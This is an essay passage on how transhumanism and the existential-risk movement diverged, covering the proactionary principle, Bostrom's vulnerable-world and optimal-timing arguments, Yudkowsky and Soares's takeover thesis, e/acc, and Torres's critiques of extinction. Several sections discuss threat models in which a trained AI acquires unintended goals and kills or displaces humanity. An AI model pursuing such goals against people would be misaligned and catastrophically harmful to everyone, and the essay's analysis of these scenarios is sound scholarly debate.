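Bostrom's association could publish a journal and bring enthusiasts together, but donors worried about AI could soon pay specialists to work on it directly. Bostrom and Sandberg, who had done much of the association's early work, now had full-time jobs in Oxford. So the older organisations lost leading members and much of their appeal to the donors who cared most about catastrophe.

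### Why the word "transhumanism" faded

Sandberg reprints the mission statements from the Oxford institute's website. The word "transhumanism" does not appear in any of them, even the first, which the staff wrote in the same year that Bostrom published a history of the movement.

| Date | How the institute described its aim |
|---|---|
| October 2005 | To study how technology "may change human beings and transform the human condition" |
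| October 2007 | To study how technology may affect the human condition in fundamental ways |
| October 2008 | To bring excellent scholarship to "big picture questions for humanity" |
| October 2011 | To clarify the choices that will shape humanity's long-term future |
| 2016 | To pursue questions that are important, "unduly neglected" and open to progress |
| 2017 | To explore what people can do now "to ensure a long flourishing future" |

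One explanation is that Bostrom and his colleagues wanted academic respectability. Sandberg's account of the early pressure to publish recognisable papers supports this, as does the group's choice of terms. At Oxford they wrote about "human enhancement" and "whole brain emulation", where the extropians had talked about transhumanism and uploading. In 2013 Bostrom replaced "posthumanity" with "technological maturity" when he rewrote his definitions for a policy journal. Gleiberman, in *Effective Altruism*, goes further, arguing that the change was a strategy for making transhumanism acceptable.

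But respectability explains the movement's choice of words better than its choice of subject. Enhancement was the more respectable topic. The European Union paid for research on it, and Sandberg says academic and public interest was still strong when the institute moved on. Existential risk was not yet an established field, and he recalls that many of the institute's topics drew sneers. Academic pressure also weakened later, as the movement gained its own funders, forums and research groups. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built an intellectual ecosystem outside the universities and so escaped academia's baggage, perhaps losing some of its strengths too. They were free to use the word "transhumanism" again, but it did not return to prominence. They may have had other audiences in mind by then, since members of the Oxford institute were advising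 the British parliament and the United Nations. The World Transhumanist Association had also dropped the word from its name.

The institute's priorities changed as well. Sandberg says that by 2010 its researchers expected enhancement to matter much less over the coming years than catastrophic risks and AI. They also thought the academic debate about enhancement had settled into fixed positions, so another paper would add little. The institute's hiring and conferences support his account, which also fits what Bostrom had been telling transhumanists since 1998. MIRI's new name likewise matched its research.

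Under this explanation, people could still have held the old hopes, and several plainly did. Bostrom's essay "Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up" appeared in a transhumanist anthology in 2013. In 2023 Sandberg took part in a public discussion of transhumanism, and in his history of the institute he still looks forward to "wondrous and desirable posthumanities" if humanity survives. People had put off thinking about these hopes until the danger had passed, so they had less reason to mention them in a grant application or a paper on AI safety.

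The third possible explanation is that new members had never called themselves transhumanists, so they had no label to drop. Ahmed and colleagues trace the AI safety community to three core ideas: effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety itself. Transhumanism is not one of them, and their imaginary student could go from the campus group to the AI company without encountering it. Ord came through global poverty, also independently of the extropians.

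The new recruits came too late to have begun the change. The Oxford institute had stopped describing its aim as the study of how technology changes human beings by October 2008, a year before Ord and MacAskill met, and most of the recruits came later still. But they probably made the change last, because the movement was now full of people who had never called themselves transhumanists and had little reason to start. Ahmed and colleagues' student is a single example, though, and only surveys of members can show how many of the newcomers hold transhumanist views under another name.

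## Why do transhumanists and the existential-risk movement disagree about speed and control?

The argument among members of the extropians' list reached a wide public in April 2000. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dated his alarm to a chance meeting with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998.

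Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and a large industrial plant, but Joy reasoned that making an engineered germ or a self-copying machine would mostly take knowledge, and that the product would then multiply by itself. He concluded that people should give up developing the most dangerous technologies and even searching for some kinds of knowledge. He called this relinquishment, and cited the ban on biological weapons as evidence that countries could do it. The ban is awkward evidence, because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

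Bostrom shared Joy's fears, but in 2002 he classed permanently giving up advanced technology as an existential disaster. Yudkowsky opposed any ban at the time. He now supports giving up superintelligence, at least for a very long time, and some of his oldest friends in transhumanism think this would also be a disaster.

### Who has to make the case?

More's answer to proposals like Joy's came out of the Vital Progress Summit, which the Extropy Institute held in February 2004 and Natasha Vita-More chaired. Participants attacked the precautionary principle, which in its strong form requires anyone who introduces a technology to show first that it is safe. More's *The Proactionary Principle* started from the opposite presumption, that people's freedom to innovate is highly valuable and even critical to humanity. More argued that anyone who proposes a restriction should judge the risks by the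 available science, not popular fears, and should count the harm the restriction does, including the benefits it prevents. By this reasoning, a regulator who keeps a drug off the market for five years should count the patients who die in those years as well as those whom a side effect might have harmed.

In *The Proactionary Principle* (2008), More complained that the precautionary principle strongly favours the status quo, and thought it odd that people apply it to human inventions but never to viruses or floods. Supporters of life extension took up the argument at once. A post of the same title on Fight Aging!, a site for that cause, warned that relinquishing technology leads to millions of avoidable deaths from disease and ageing.

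In a later version of *The Proactionary Principle*, More told decision-makers to put immediate threats before distant ones, more certain threats before less certain ones, and irreversible or persistent harm before temporary harm. These rules conflict when applied to superintelligence. Extinction is as irreversible as harm can be, but in the 2000s the danger looked distant and uncertain, so it ranked below ordinary hazards under two of the three rules. More also wanted each decision to include a trigger for revisiting it when conditions changed, which is sensible for a pesticide but fails for an existential disaster, because nobody could revisit the decision afterward.

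Differential technological development, which puts protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, shifted Bostrom's focus from whether to allow a technology to when it should arrive. He and More both opposed permanent bans and saw delaying a useful technology as a loss. They differ over technologies that are useful now but could be catastrophic later. More would leave developers free until somebody had made the case for a restriction, while Bostrom would hold the technology back until protection against it was ready, even if many people wanted it sooner.

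His policy is hard to carry out. Research on how a virus spreads helps both people who make vaccines and people who make weapons, so nobody can classify it as simply protective or dangerous. If one country slows its own work, another may just finish first.

### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom asked how much control people would need if a very destructive technology turned out to be easy to make. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thought people had avoided one through luck rather than care. Nuclear weapons happen to need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. He imagined that physicists had instead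 found a way to cause a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and an electric current. Millions of people could then have destroyed a city, including the few who would have wanted to.

The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave what Bostrom called the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, or solve problems that require global cooperation. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would act destructively even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of half of world output for more than a decade. Humanity could recover from that, so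 the hypothesis covers more than existential risk.

Bostrom doubted that slowing down invention would be enough. He examined extremely effective policing and global government, and illustrated the policing with a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear around the neck. AI would screen the recordings and pass anything suspicious to human officers. He estimated that the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

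Bostrom did not propose installing such a surveillance system now, and he warned that it could make tyranny worse or permanent. But he said that people would need it in some possible worlds, whereas the extropians trusted spontaneous order. The proactionary principle offers no good way to deal with a world in which any angry person can destroy a city. But a surveillance state would have to stay decent for as long as the danger lasts, and Bostrom has no good answer to the risk that a single bad government could turn it against everyone.

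The same disagreement has come back over AI. On a panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training the most advanced systems. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the brain-implant entrepreneur Max Hodak said a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". That seems exaggerated for a short ban, because training the most advanced systems takes very large data centres, which inspectors can find without watching everybody. His claim becomes more plausible the longer a ban lasts, because better methods would let smaller groups train dangerous systems on fewer chips.

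The sociologist Steve Fuller objects to the attitude behind such proposals. In *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), he and Veronika Lipinska turned More's principle into a political programme in which the state would encourage people to take part in risky experiments and compensate those who were harmed. Fuller considers willingness to take large risks a defining human trait, and he has argued that existential-risk thinking is untranshumanist because it puts avoiding the worst outcomes ahead of humans becoming something better.

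The charge fits some of the movement's proposals better than it fits Bostrom's maxipok rule, which also treats a failure to develop as a disaster. Fuller's own programme also depends on survivors to learn from the failed experiment and compensate the victims, which nobody could do after an extinction.

### What a year of delay costs the living

If superintelligence would end ageing, people who die while others are making it safe lose the very long lives it would have given them. Bostrom raised this point in 2003, noting that the case for delay looks different to someone who cares only about people who already exist.

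About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. On a person-affecting view, a year's delay is justified only if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points or more. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses a similar figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which comes to 62 million a year, or 0.76 per cent of a population of 8.2 billion. At this rate, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point justifies about sixteen months of delay, compared with ten million years on the total utilitarian view.

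The 0.75-point threshold applies when the risk is low. If superintelligence has a 50% chance of killing everyone, each person who dies during the delay had a 50% chance of dying anyway, so cutting the risk by about 0.38 points is enough to justify the delay.

Other assumptions affect the result more. The sum treats every death as one that superintelligence would have prevented. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research on ageing, has attributed about two thirds of deaths to it, and if superintelligence prevented only those, the required cut in risk would fall to about half a point. The sum also treats each person's loss as equal. This is reasonable if every survivor gains a thousand years, because someone who dies at eighty then loses almost as much as a child does. If superintelligence added only twenty years, the young would lose far more from extinction than the old would from delay,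 and a much smaller cut in risk would justify waiting. The sum gives no weight to people who are not yet born, and giving them even a little makes long delays easier to justify.

Bostrom's 2026 working paper is the fullest treatment of the question. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to have a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play walks away unharmed.

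He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Without it, people have on average 40 more years to live. With it, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

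so for any risk below about 97 per cent. This result is very sensitive to the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 per cent. Nor does a gain in average life expectancy show that people should accept the gamble. Bostrom himself observes that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot.

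People can also wait, and he models this too. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Expected lifespan is greatest if people launch when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5 per cent and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, *r* is about 0.105, and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Another year of work would then cut the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2 per cent of people would lose the long life they would otherwise have had.

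The weak point is the 2.5 per cent. Bostrom gets it by dividing one by the 40 years that people have left on average, as if they were equally likely to die at every age. In fact only about 0.76 per cent die each year, because the world's population is young and most of its deaths are decades away. His model therefore makes a short delay look more than three times as deadly as it would be. With the actual death rate, the best time to launch comes when the risk is about 6 per cent, and the waits are much longer:

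| Risk if launched today | Best wait if 2.5% die each year | Best wait if 0.76% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 20 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 24 years |

The times in the last column are somewhat too long, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. The 10 per cent rate of progress is only an illustration. Nobody knows how large the risk is or how fast safety work reduces it. But someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent or more can have a strong reason to wait, even if they give no weight to future generations.

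Bostrom adds that if people care less about the distant future, they should usually wait longer to launch superintelligence, because the extra centuries of life count for less. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, they should wait less. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving priority to the worst off would mean launching sooner. If other research found an effective treatment for ageing first, people could reasonably wait decades.

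Bostrom summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of becoming a superintelligence, because researchers can then test the actual system. In his models, it is often best to pause at that point for between a few months and a few years.

This advice assumes that somebody can pause development when the time comes. Bostrom thinks the safest kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, but he notes that leads are now only a few months long. A government or group of governments could enforce a longer pause, but he lists many ways it could go wrong. Work could move to secret or military programmes. Computers could keep improving during the pause, making progress explosive when it ends. The authorities could build a powerful apparatus of control, or the pause could become permanent.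 He doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are.

Readers have disagreed about how far Bostrom's views moved in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) called the paper a striking evolution in his thinking. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called it an argument for accelerationism, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances. There is little evidence of a conversion. In the paper's online post, Bostrom explains that he had also meant to analyse the timing that would minimise existential risk, but left it out for length. He had also said in 2002 that he wanted superintelligence early. He has changed what he chooses to calculate, though, and a reader who sees only the newer calculation will come away with very different advice.

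A person-affecting view can also be selfish. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that developers who cared about their own survival should accept a higher risk. Older executives may therefore want to launch AGI sooner than younger people would.

### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued that a superintelligence built by any company or group anywhere, with anything remotely like current techniques, is almost certain to kill everyone (thesis quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die*). If they are right, none of this arithmetic supports building one.

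Yudkowsky and Soares start their argument from how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system's outputs score well, so they grow the system more than they design it, and they cannot tell from the numbers what its goals are. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour during training. Evolution gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, but humans went on to invent sweeteners that supply none. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's goals to drift from its makers' intentions in the same way. They think that once an AI is much more capable than people, it will have other uses for the matter and energy that keep them alive, and that people will lose the struggle with no chance to learn from the failure and try again.

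They want an international treaty that bans further progress towards superintelligence, including research on better algorithms, and puts the most powerful computer chips under supervision. States that sign would have to be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules.

The claim that training gives an AI unintended goals is better supported than the claim that those goals would lead to everyone's death. The second claim also requires that the goals leave almost no room for human beings and that no other AI or institution can restrain the system. Transhumanist critics have mostly attacked this second claim.

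Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped establish the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), has made this attack since 2010. He was once head of research at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky visited his company in 2000 to persuade its staff to stop, or at least to think hard about safety, and that on the same visit Yudkowsky showed him a programming language he was designing for building AGI.

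In a 2010 blog post, "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea", Goertzel accepted that AGI might kill everyone but saw no good argument that it almost certainly would. One of the institute's arguments was that a mind chosen at random from all possible minds would almost never care about humans. He replied that people will build their "mind children" rather than choose them at random, and will give them some version of human values and the initial purpose of serving at least some humans. This is a good answer to the argument about random minds, but Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book does not rely on that argument. They say that training itself produces the wrong goals, even when the developers want the right ones.

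In 2025 Goertzel added that intelligence and good values tend to develop together. He noted that mammals are more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that humans extend their compassion more widely than other mammals do. He also wants thousands of independent groups to build and govern AGI, so that no narrow purpose dominates. The comparison with animals is weak support, because mammals evolved to care for their young, whereas a machine would need somebody to supply a substitute for that evolution. Many independent groups could keep each other in check, but they would also create many chances for a fatal mistake.

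In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel said a superintelligence might well converge on compassion even if it started out nasty. He had tried to convince himself of this but had not "quite managed to yet". He still wants to hurry, because he thinks beneficial superintelligence may be the only thing that can stop humanity from destroying itself. In 2000, Yudkowsky gave almost the same reason for hurrying.

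In "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity" (2023), More attacks the habit of counting only one kind of loss, applying the thinking behind the proactionary principle to AI. David Wood, a British futurist sympathetic to transhumanism, objected in *The rise of AI* (2023) that More had reduced humanity's choices to two. Wood wanted people to study where regulation had worked or failed in other industries, and then to look separately at what is new about advanced AI. More disputed Wood's reading in a short comment under the post.

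More also doubts that the change will be sudden. In the extropians' 1998 discussion with Vinge, he argued that economic and institutional limits would slow even a very intelligent machine. He returned to the subject in two 2025 Substack essays, "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity". If he is right, people will have time to notice dangerous systems and correct them, which makes the proactionary method of acting first and adjusting later much safer. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve therefore also disagree about how much control is needed in advance.

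The computer scientist Mark Miller, who worked with Drexler in the 1980s, has a different fear, which applies the old worry about central power to machines. He debated Yudkowsky for four hours at the Foresight Institute, in an episode subtitled "Similar premises, opposite conclusions" (Foresight Institute's *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller*). According to the Lifeboat Foundation, Miller thinks the greatest danger is a single superintelligence that dominates everything, and he argues that a pause would make this more likely.

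### Four old friends in January 2026

More, Vita-More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky argued about all this at an online Humanity+ event on 9 January 2026. Vita-More (2025) had announced it in *AI and Human Change* as a conversation between "four longtime friends with different views". Two written accounts of the event agree on the main positions. One is by a Mindplex reporter who says he belongs to the transhumanist camp, and the other is Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary.

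Yudkowsky objected to any superintelligence that works as a black box, whether or not it is a language model. He thought people would need a very different and far more transparent technology to have a chance, and the industry's behavior made him doubt that even this would be enough. Research that lets people read an AI's internal workings did not reassure him. He compared it to playing a game against an alien whose mind you have learned to read, but who is smarter than you and still getting smarter.

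Vita-More asked him what should happen if somebody broke a treaty. He imagined North Korea trying to build superintelligence after the United States and China had agreed that nobody would. The two powers would then bomb North Korea's data centres with conventional weapons. According to Mindplex, he would call this a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing started a conventional war.

More answered that everyone alive is already dying of ageing and that AGI could help, so stopping it would also let people die. He thought that only a global authoritarian regime could prevent people from building it. He also saw no reason why many AIs with different origins and training should all turn against humans, and thought some might settle for a good enough result or make trade-offs. Yudkowsky replied that something with a thousand objectives, none of them friendly to you, will treat you much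 as something with one objective would. He gave the example of Bill Gates, who wants many different things but will not give you a billion dollars.

The reply shows that variety alone does not protect people. It doesn't show that they would have no bargaining power, and trade with a much richer party can leave the poorer one alive and better off. The real disagreement between More and Yudkowsky is whether that holds when the richer party could take everything. More also argued that language models were running into limits and might never become superintelligent, but this doesn't answer an objection to black boxes in general.

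Sandberg took a position between them. He thought approximate safety might be enough, since human brains are also messy, with unclear and changeable goals. He described several imperfect layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. He admitted that this protection will eventually fail, and that the practical question is whether people can add enough layers. He said that nuclear weapons need control from above, while antivirus companies and friendly hackers manage computer viruses well enough from below, and that AI may fall somewhere in between. He took treaties seriously, but pointed out that AI is becoming more efficient and so harder to monitor than uranium enrichment. In the near term he worried more about people who use AI to do harm. According to Stellar Moments, he said he had come alarmingly close to a biological weapon with a language model's help.

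Vita-More wanted people to adapt along with AI and merge with it where that helps. Stellar Moments also credits her with "bilateral alignment", the idea that people and machines should each give some weight to the other's preferences, though Mindplex reports the idea without attributing it to her. She did remark that the four of them were good people who had known each other for decades and still weren't aligned. This suggests that people can live with some misalignment. But the four have roughly equal power, and nobody in the argument expects a superintelligence to have about as much power as people do.

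Yudkowsky said they differed in their predictions, not their values. This is largely right for high risks. If More put the risk at 80 per cent and thought a delay would reduce it, his own concern for people who are dying would favour waiting. If they agreed on a risk of 5 per cent, their values would matter a great deal, because a person-affecting view could favour launching at once, while a total utilitarian would still accept a delay of thousands of years for a little more safety.

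### Effective accelerationism

A newer movement, effective accelerationism or e/acc, rejects the compromise. It began online in 2022, and its name is a mocking reference to effective altruism. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote as "Beff Jezos". In "Notes on e/acc principles and tenets" (2022), he and a writer called bayeslord described life and civilisation as products of thermodynamics. They argued that matter tends to organise itself into forms that capture and use up energy more effectively, and that intelligence and markets are powerful ways of doing so. They wanted people to follow this "will of the universe" and help civilisation grow.

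Much of this comes from extropianism, or at least closely resembles it: boundless expansion, optimism as a reason to act, trust in markets, and dislike of central control. The physics also has a precedent in the word "extropy", but More used the word differently. In *The Extropian Principles* (1998), he defined extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement, and said that transhumanists centre their values on human well-being. In *Principles of Extropy* (2003), he added that extropy is only a metaphor for what helps people flourish, not a "real entity or force".

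Verdon and bayeslord weaken their case by taking the metaphor literally. Even if the universe does tend towards greater use of energy, it doesn't follow that the tendency is good, since destructive things such as forest fires also use energy very effectively.

They also dropped More's central concern with the individual's longer life and self-improvement. The e/acc notes put the growth of civilisation first and state that e/acc, in contrast to transhumanism, has no particular allegiance to biological life.

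The investor Marc Andreessen revived the argument from individual lives in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), which names Beff Jezos among its heroes. He wrote that slowing AI down will lead to deaths, and that a death AI could have prevented is a form of murder. He also listed existential risk among the ideas behind a campaign of demoralisation against technology. His appeal to preventable deaths repeats only half of More's 2004 argument. More asked anyone who wanted a restriction to count the lives that would be lost because of it, but also to assess the risks and give irreversible harm priority over temporary harm. Andreessen leaves out those last two steps, and he has no reason to include them if he regards existential risk as propaganda against technology.

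## Does saving humanity mean saving our species?

More and Yudkowsky both want humanity to survive, but neither means only *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom defined existential risk in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which covers altered descendants, uploaded minds and machines as well as people like us. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in a well-known case for longtermism, use "human" for any descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, including non-biological ones. Someone who uses the word this way can work to prevent human extinction and not mind if our species eventually dies out.

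Émile Torres, a philosopher who promoted longtermism for about a decade before becoming one of its fiercest critics, thinks this vocabulary hides a deep disagreement. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) points out that two people can agree that human extinction should never happen even if one is working to create the species that will replace ours and the other finds that prospect repugnant.

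### Terminal and final extinction

Torres distinguished several meanings of extinction in a Salon article (2023). Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out for ever. Final extinction happens if it also leaves no successors, so our species could undergo terminal extinction without final extinction. The table shows how both terms, and Bostrom's definition of existential risk, apply to four cases.

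| Case | Terminal extinction? | Final extinction? | Existential disaster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People gradually choose to enhance themselves | Only if no *Homo sapiens* remain | No | No, unless it goes permanently wrong |
| Digital minds that we would value replace us | Yes | No | Not necessarily |
| An AI that values nothing replaces us | Yes | Depends on what counts as a successor | Yes |

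Almost everyone judges the pandemic the same way. Gradual enhancement is harder to classify than it looks, because *Homo sapiens* is a biological category. A woman with a brain implant and a lifespan of 300 years would still belong to it, as would her children. Most of what transhumanists have asked for, including an end to ageing, would not end the species. It would end only if everyone moved into computers or changed their descendants' genes so much that biologists would call them a different species.

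The last case shows that final extinction isn't quite what the existential-risk movement fears. Torres points out that a superintelligence that killed everyone would itself be intelligent and have originated on Earth, so "humanity", as Bostrom defines it, would not have gone extinct. That is a fair criticism of the wording, but Bostrom also counts a permanent and drastic loss of potential as an existential disaster, and he plainly meant to include this case. In *Superintelligence* he imagined a civilisation full of technological marvels with nobody conscious to enjoy them, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. Torres uses a third term, normative extinction, for a future in which our successors lack something they ought to have.

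People have to decide what they value about humans before they can say whether humanity has survived. *‘Humanity’*, a philosophical paper on the different senses of the word, argues that whether we ought to prevent extinction often depends on what we take humanity to be, which depends on what we value about humans. A digital mind could preserve what matters to someone who values the capacity for love and curiosity, but not to someone who values this particular family of primates, with its bodies and history.

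### What would Yudkowsky accept?

In October 2025, a month after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, Torres accused Yudkowsky and Soares of concealing their real aims. Torres argues in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* that readers will take the book as a plea to save our species, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares care only about avoiding final extinction. According to Torres, they want a superintelligence they can control, which would create a posthuman world with no place for *Homo sapiens*. Torres concludes that our species dies out whether or not the superintelligence is controllable.

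Torres offers four pieces of evidence, which support different parts of this charge.

The first is a footnote in a 2024 report from MIRI, the institute that Soares leads. As Torres quotes it, MIRI held that "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic", but wanted humanity to build them only after learning how to do so safely. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that humanity could still decide not to build superintelligence. A reader could easily take that to mean never, so Torres has found a real omission. But the footnote doesn't mention ending the species. It also doesn't support Torres's statement that the two men want superintelligence as quickly as possible, because it makes safety a condition and gives no date.

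The second comes from a conversation with the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram in November 2024. As Torres quotes him, Yudkowsky said he did not mind being replaced by a better organism: "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better." The two men talked for more than four hours, and MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024) lists "species succession" as a topic about twenty minutes in. The remark fits what Yudkowsky has written since *Value Is Fragile*. He objects to a future without anything worth valuing, not to a change of species in itself.

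The third is the most damaging. Daniel Faggella interviewed Yudkowsky for *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, an episode of The Trajectory, his podcast about what should come after humanity. According to Torres, Yudkowsky told Faggella that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only way, and a reliable one, to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, he would "ultimately make that trade-off". He added that this is not the trade-off people face. That qualification matters a great deal for judging what he wants anyone to do, but less for judging what he values. In the imagined case, he would accept the terminal extinction of our species by sacrifice, whether or not the people who died had agreed.

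In the fourth, Yudkowsky wondered whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once people could have transhuman ones, and compared an unenhanced child to a disabled one in language that Torres rightly calls offensive. He pictured "beings of light" enjoying themselves in a computer powered by the sun. Torres then presents him as callously suggesting that someone "clear all the humans off the Earth" and turn the planet into a park, but the longer quotation in the same article gives a different impression. Yudkowsky introduced the idea with "maybe there's enough real sentiment in people", apparently meaning that people might be too fond of the Earth to take it apart for materials. He was talking about where humans would live, and in the same passage he accepted that an existing person might choose eternal youth and refuse any brain upgrade.

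All three spoken remarks are Yudkowsky's, so they show little about Soares. They are also Torres's excerpts from long, unscripted conversations, and two contain ellipses. Even so, they support the claim that Yudkowsky does not treat the survival of *Homo sapiens* as an end in itself. So does an earlier comment, which Torres reported in Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*. When someone asked Yudkowsky in 2023 how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he answered that there should be enough survivors for a viable population, because there would then still be "a chance of reaching the stars someday". Anyone who expects AGI to kill everybody has a reason to prefer some survivors to none, even if they never reach the stars, but Yudkowsky gave the chance of reaching them as his reason.

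Torres also predicts that even a controllable superintelligence would eliminate our species, but these quotations don't establish that. Under Coherent Extrapolated Volition, for instance, the machine would keep *Homo sapiens* if people turned out to want that. The species would disappear only if people stopped wanting to keep it or somebody overrode them.

Torres's own position complicates the dispute. In the 2025 bioethics paper, Torres describes three views of whether extinction is bad and why. On the equivalence view, it is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. On further-loss views, it is also bad because of what it prevents, such as the future happy lives that total utilitarians would count. Pro-extinctionists think things are better once everyone is gone. Torres holds the equivalence view, with some qualifications, and accepts its consequence that our extinction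 would not be bad at all if everybody freely decided not to have children.

The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, whom Torres quotes, thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". On his principles, though, a world that replaced us with much happier minds could be an improvement. An equivalence theorist and a total utilitarian can therefore give opposite verdicts on both childlessness and replacement. But if nobody does wrong when the species ends through voluntary childlessness, it is hard to see why ending it through voluntary enhancement would be wrong. In *Under a Mask*, Torres writes that we should value our species as an end in itself, which would explain the difference but is hard to reconcile with the equivalence view. That leaves the objection to killing people or forcing change on them, which many transhumanists share.

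### Changing people and killing them

The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if humanity died out, distinguishes a killing-extinction, in which something kills people against their will, from a dying-extinction, in which they stop having children and live out their lives. Enhancement offers a third way for a species to end, in which people or their children change but neither die early nor go without descendants.

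Bostrom defended this possibility in "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005), his reply to Leon Kass, Francis Fukuyama and other bioconservatives, who feared that becoming posthuman might be degrading and that posthumans might threaten everyone else. He distinguished dignity as the moral status that entitles a person to basic respect from dignity as a kind of excellence or nobility, which people can have more or less of. He argued that posthumans could have both, because dignity depends on what someone is and could become, not on how they originated. He also denied that giving posthumans full moral status would take it away from anyone else, since Western societies had extended it to women and to people of other races without depriving those who already had it.

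Bostrom argued that adults should have morphological freedom, meaning broad discretion over what technology does to their own bodies, and that parents should normally choose which reproductive technologies to use. Under these rules nobody has to become posthuman, and *Homo sapiens* lasts as long as some people want to remain *Homo sapiens* and have children like themselves.

This is a good answer to the charge that transhumanists want to get rid of existing people, but it has limits. Children cannot consent to the genes their parents pick. Bostrom replied that they don't consent to the genes they get by chance either. That is true, but parents who choose are responsible for the outcome in a way that parents who leave it to chance are not. A formal right to stay unenhanced is also worth little if people who use it cannot find work or afford land, and Bostrom himself had described that kind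 of competitive pressure in 2002. His examples of widening moral status involve people of roughly equal ability, whereas unenhanced people would have to rely on the goodwill of posthumans who could take what they wanted.

Yudkowsky would let a living person refuse enhancement, but his remark about children expresses doubt that people should go on having unenhanced children. If everyone adopted that view, no one would die or lose a choice about their own body as a result, but our species would shrink to the people already alive. Individual consent protects persons without protecting the species, so people who care about the species for its own sake need a different argument.

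The freedom to stay as we are is also weaker for humanity as a whole than for individuals. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, a critical book on existential risk, objects that Bostrom's definition of it makes glorious posthuman futures obligatory rather than just possible. His switch from posthumanity to technological maturity answers only part of this objection, since permanently giving up the technology would still count as a disaster. The chapter also objects to his treatment of past genocides as disasters from which humanity recovered. That objection applies to replacing humanity too, because a definition based only on whether some worthwhile intelligence survives leaves out what happened to the people it replaced.

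In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that humanity survives, everything goes well, and machines can do any job better than humans, including bringing up children and making discoveries. He asks what would give a life purpose if nobody's effort were needed. His suggestions include pleasure, a richer appreciation of beauty, activities worth doing for their own sake, and goals that people set for themselves or for one another, as players do in a game. The problem arises because Bostrom wants the future to be good for beings like us. Someone who simply wanted the universe full of valuable minds could avoid it by designing minds that were never bored.

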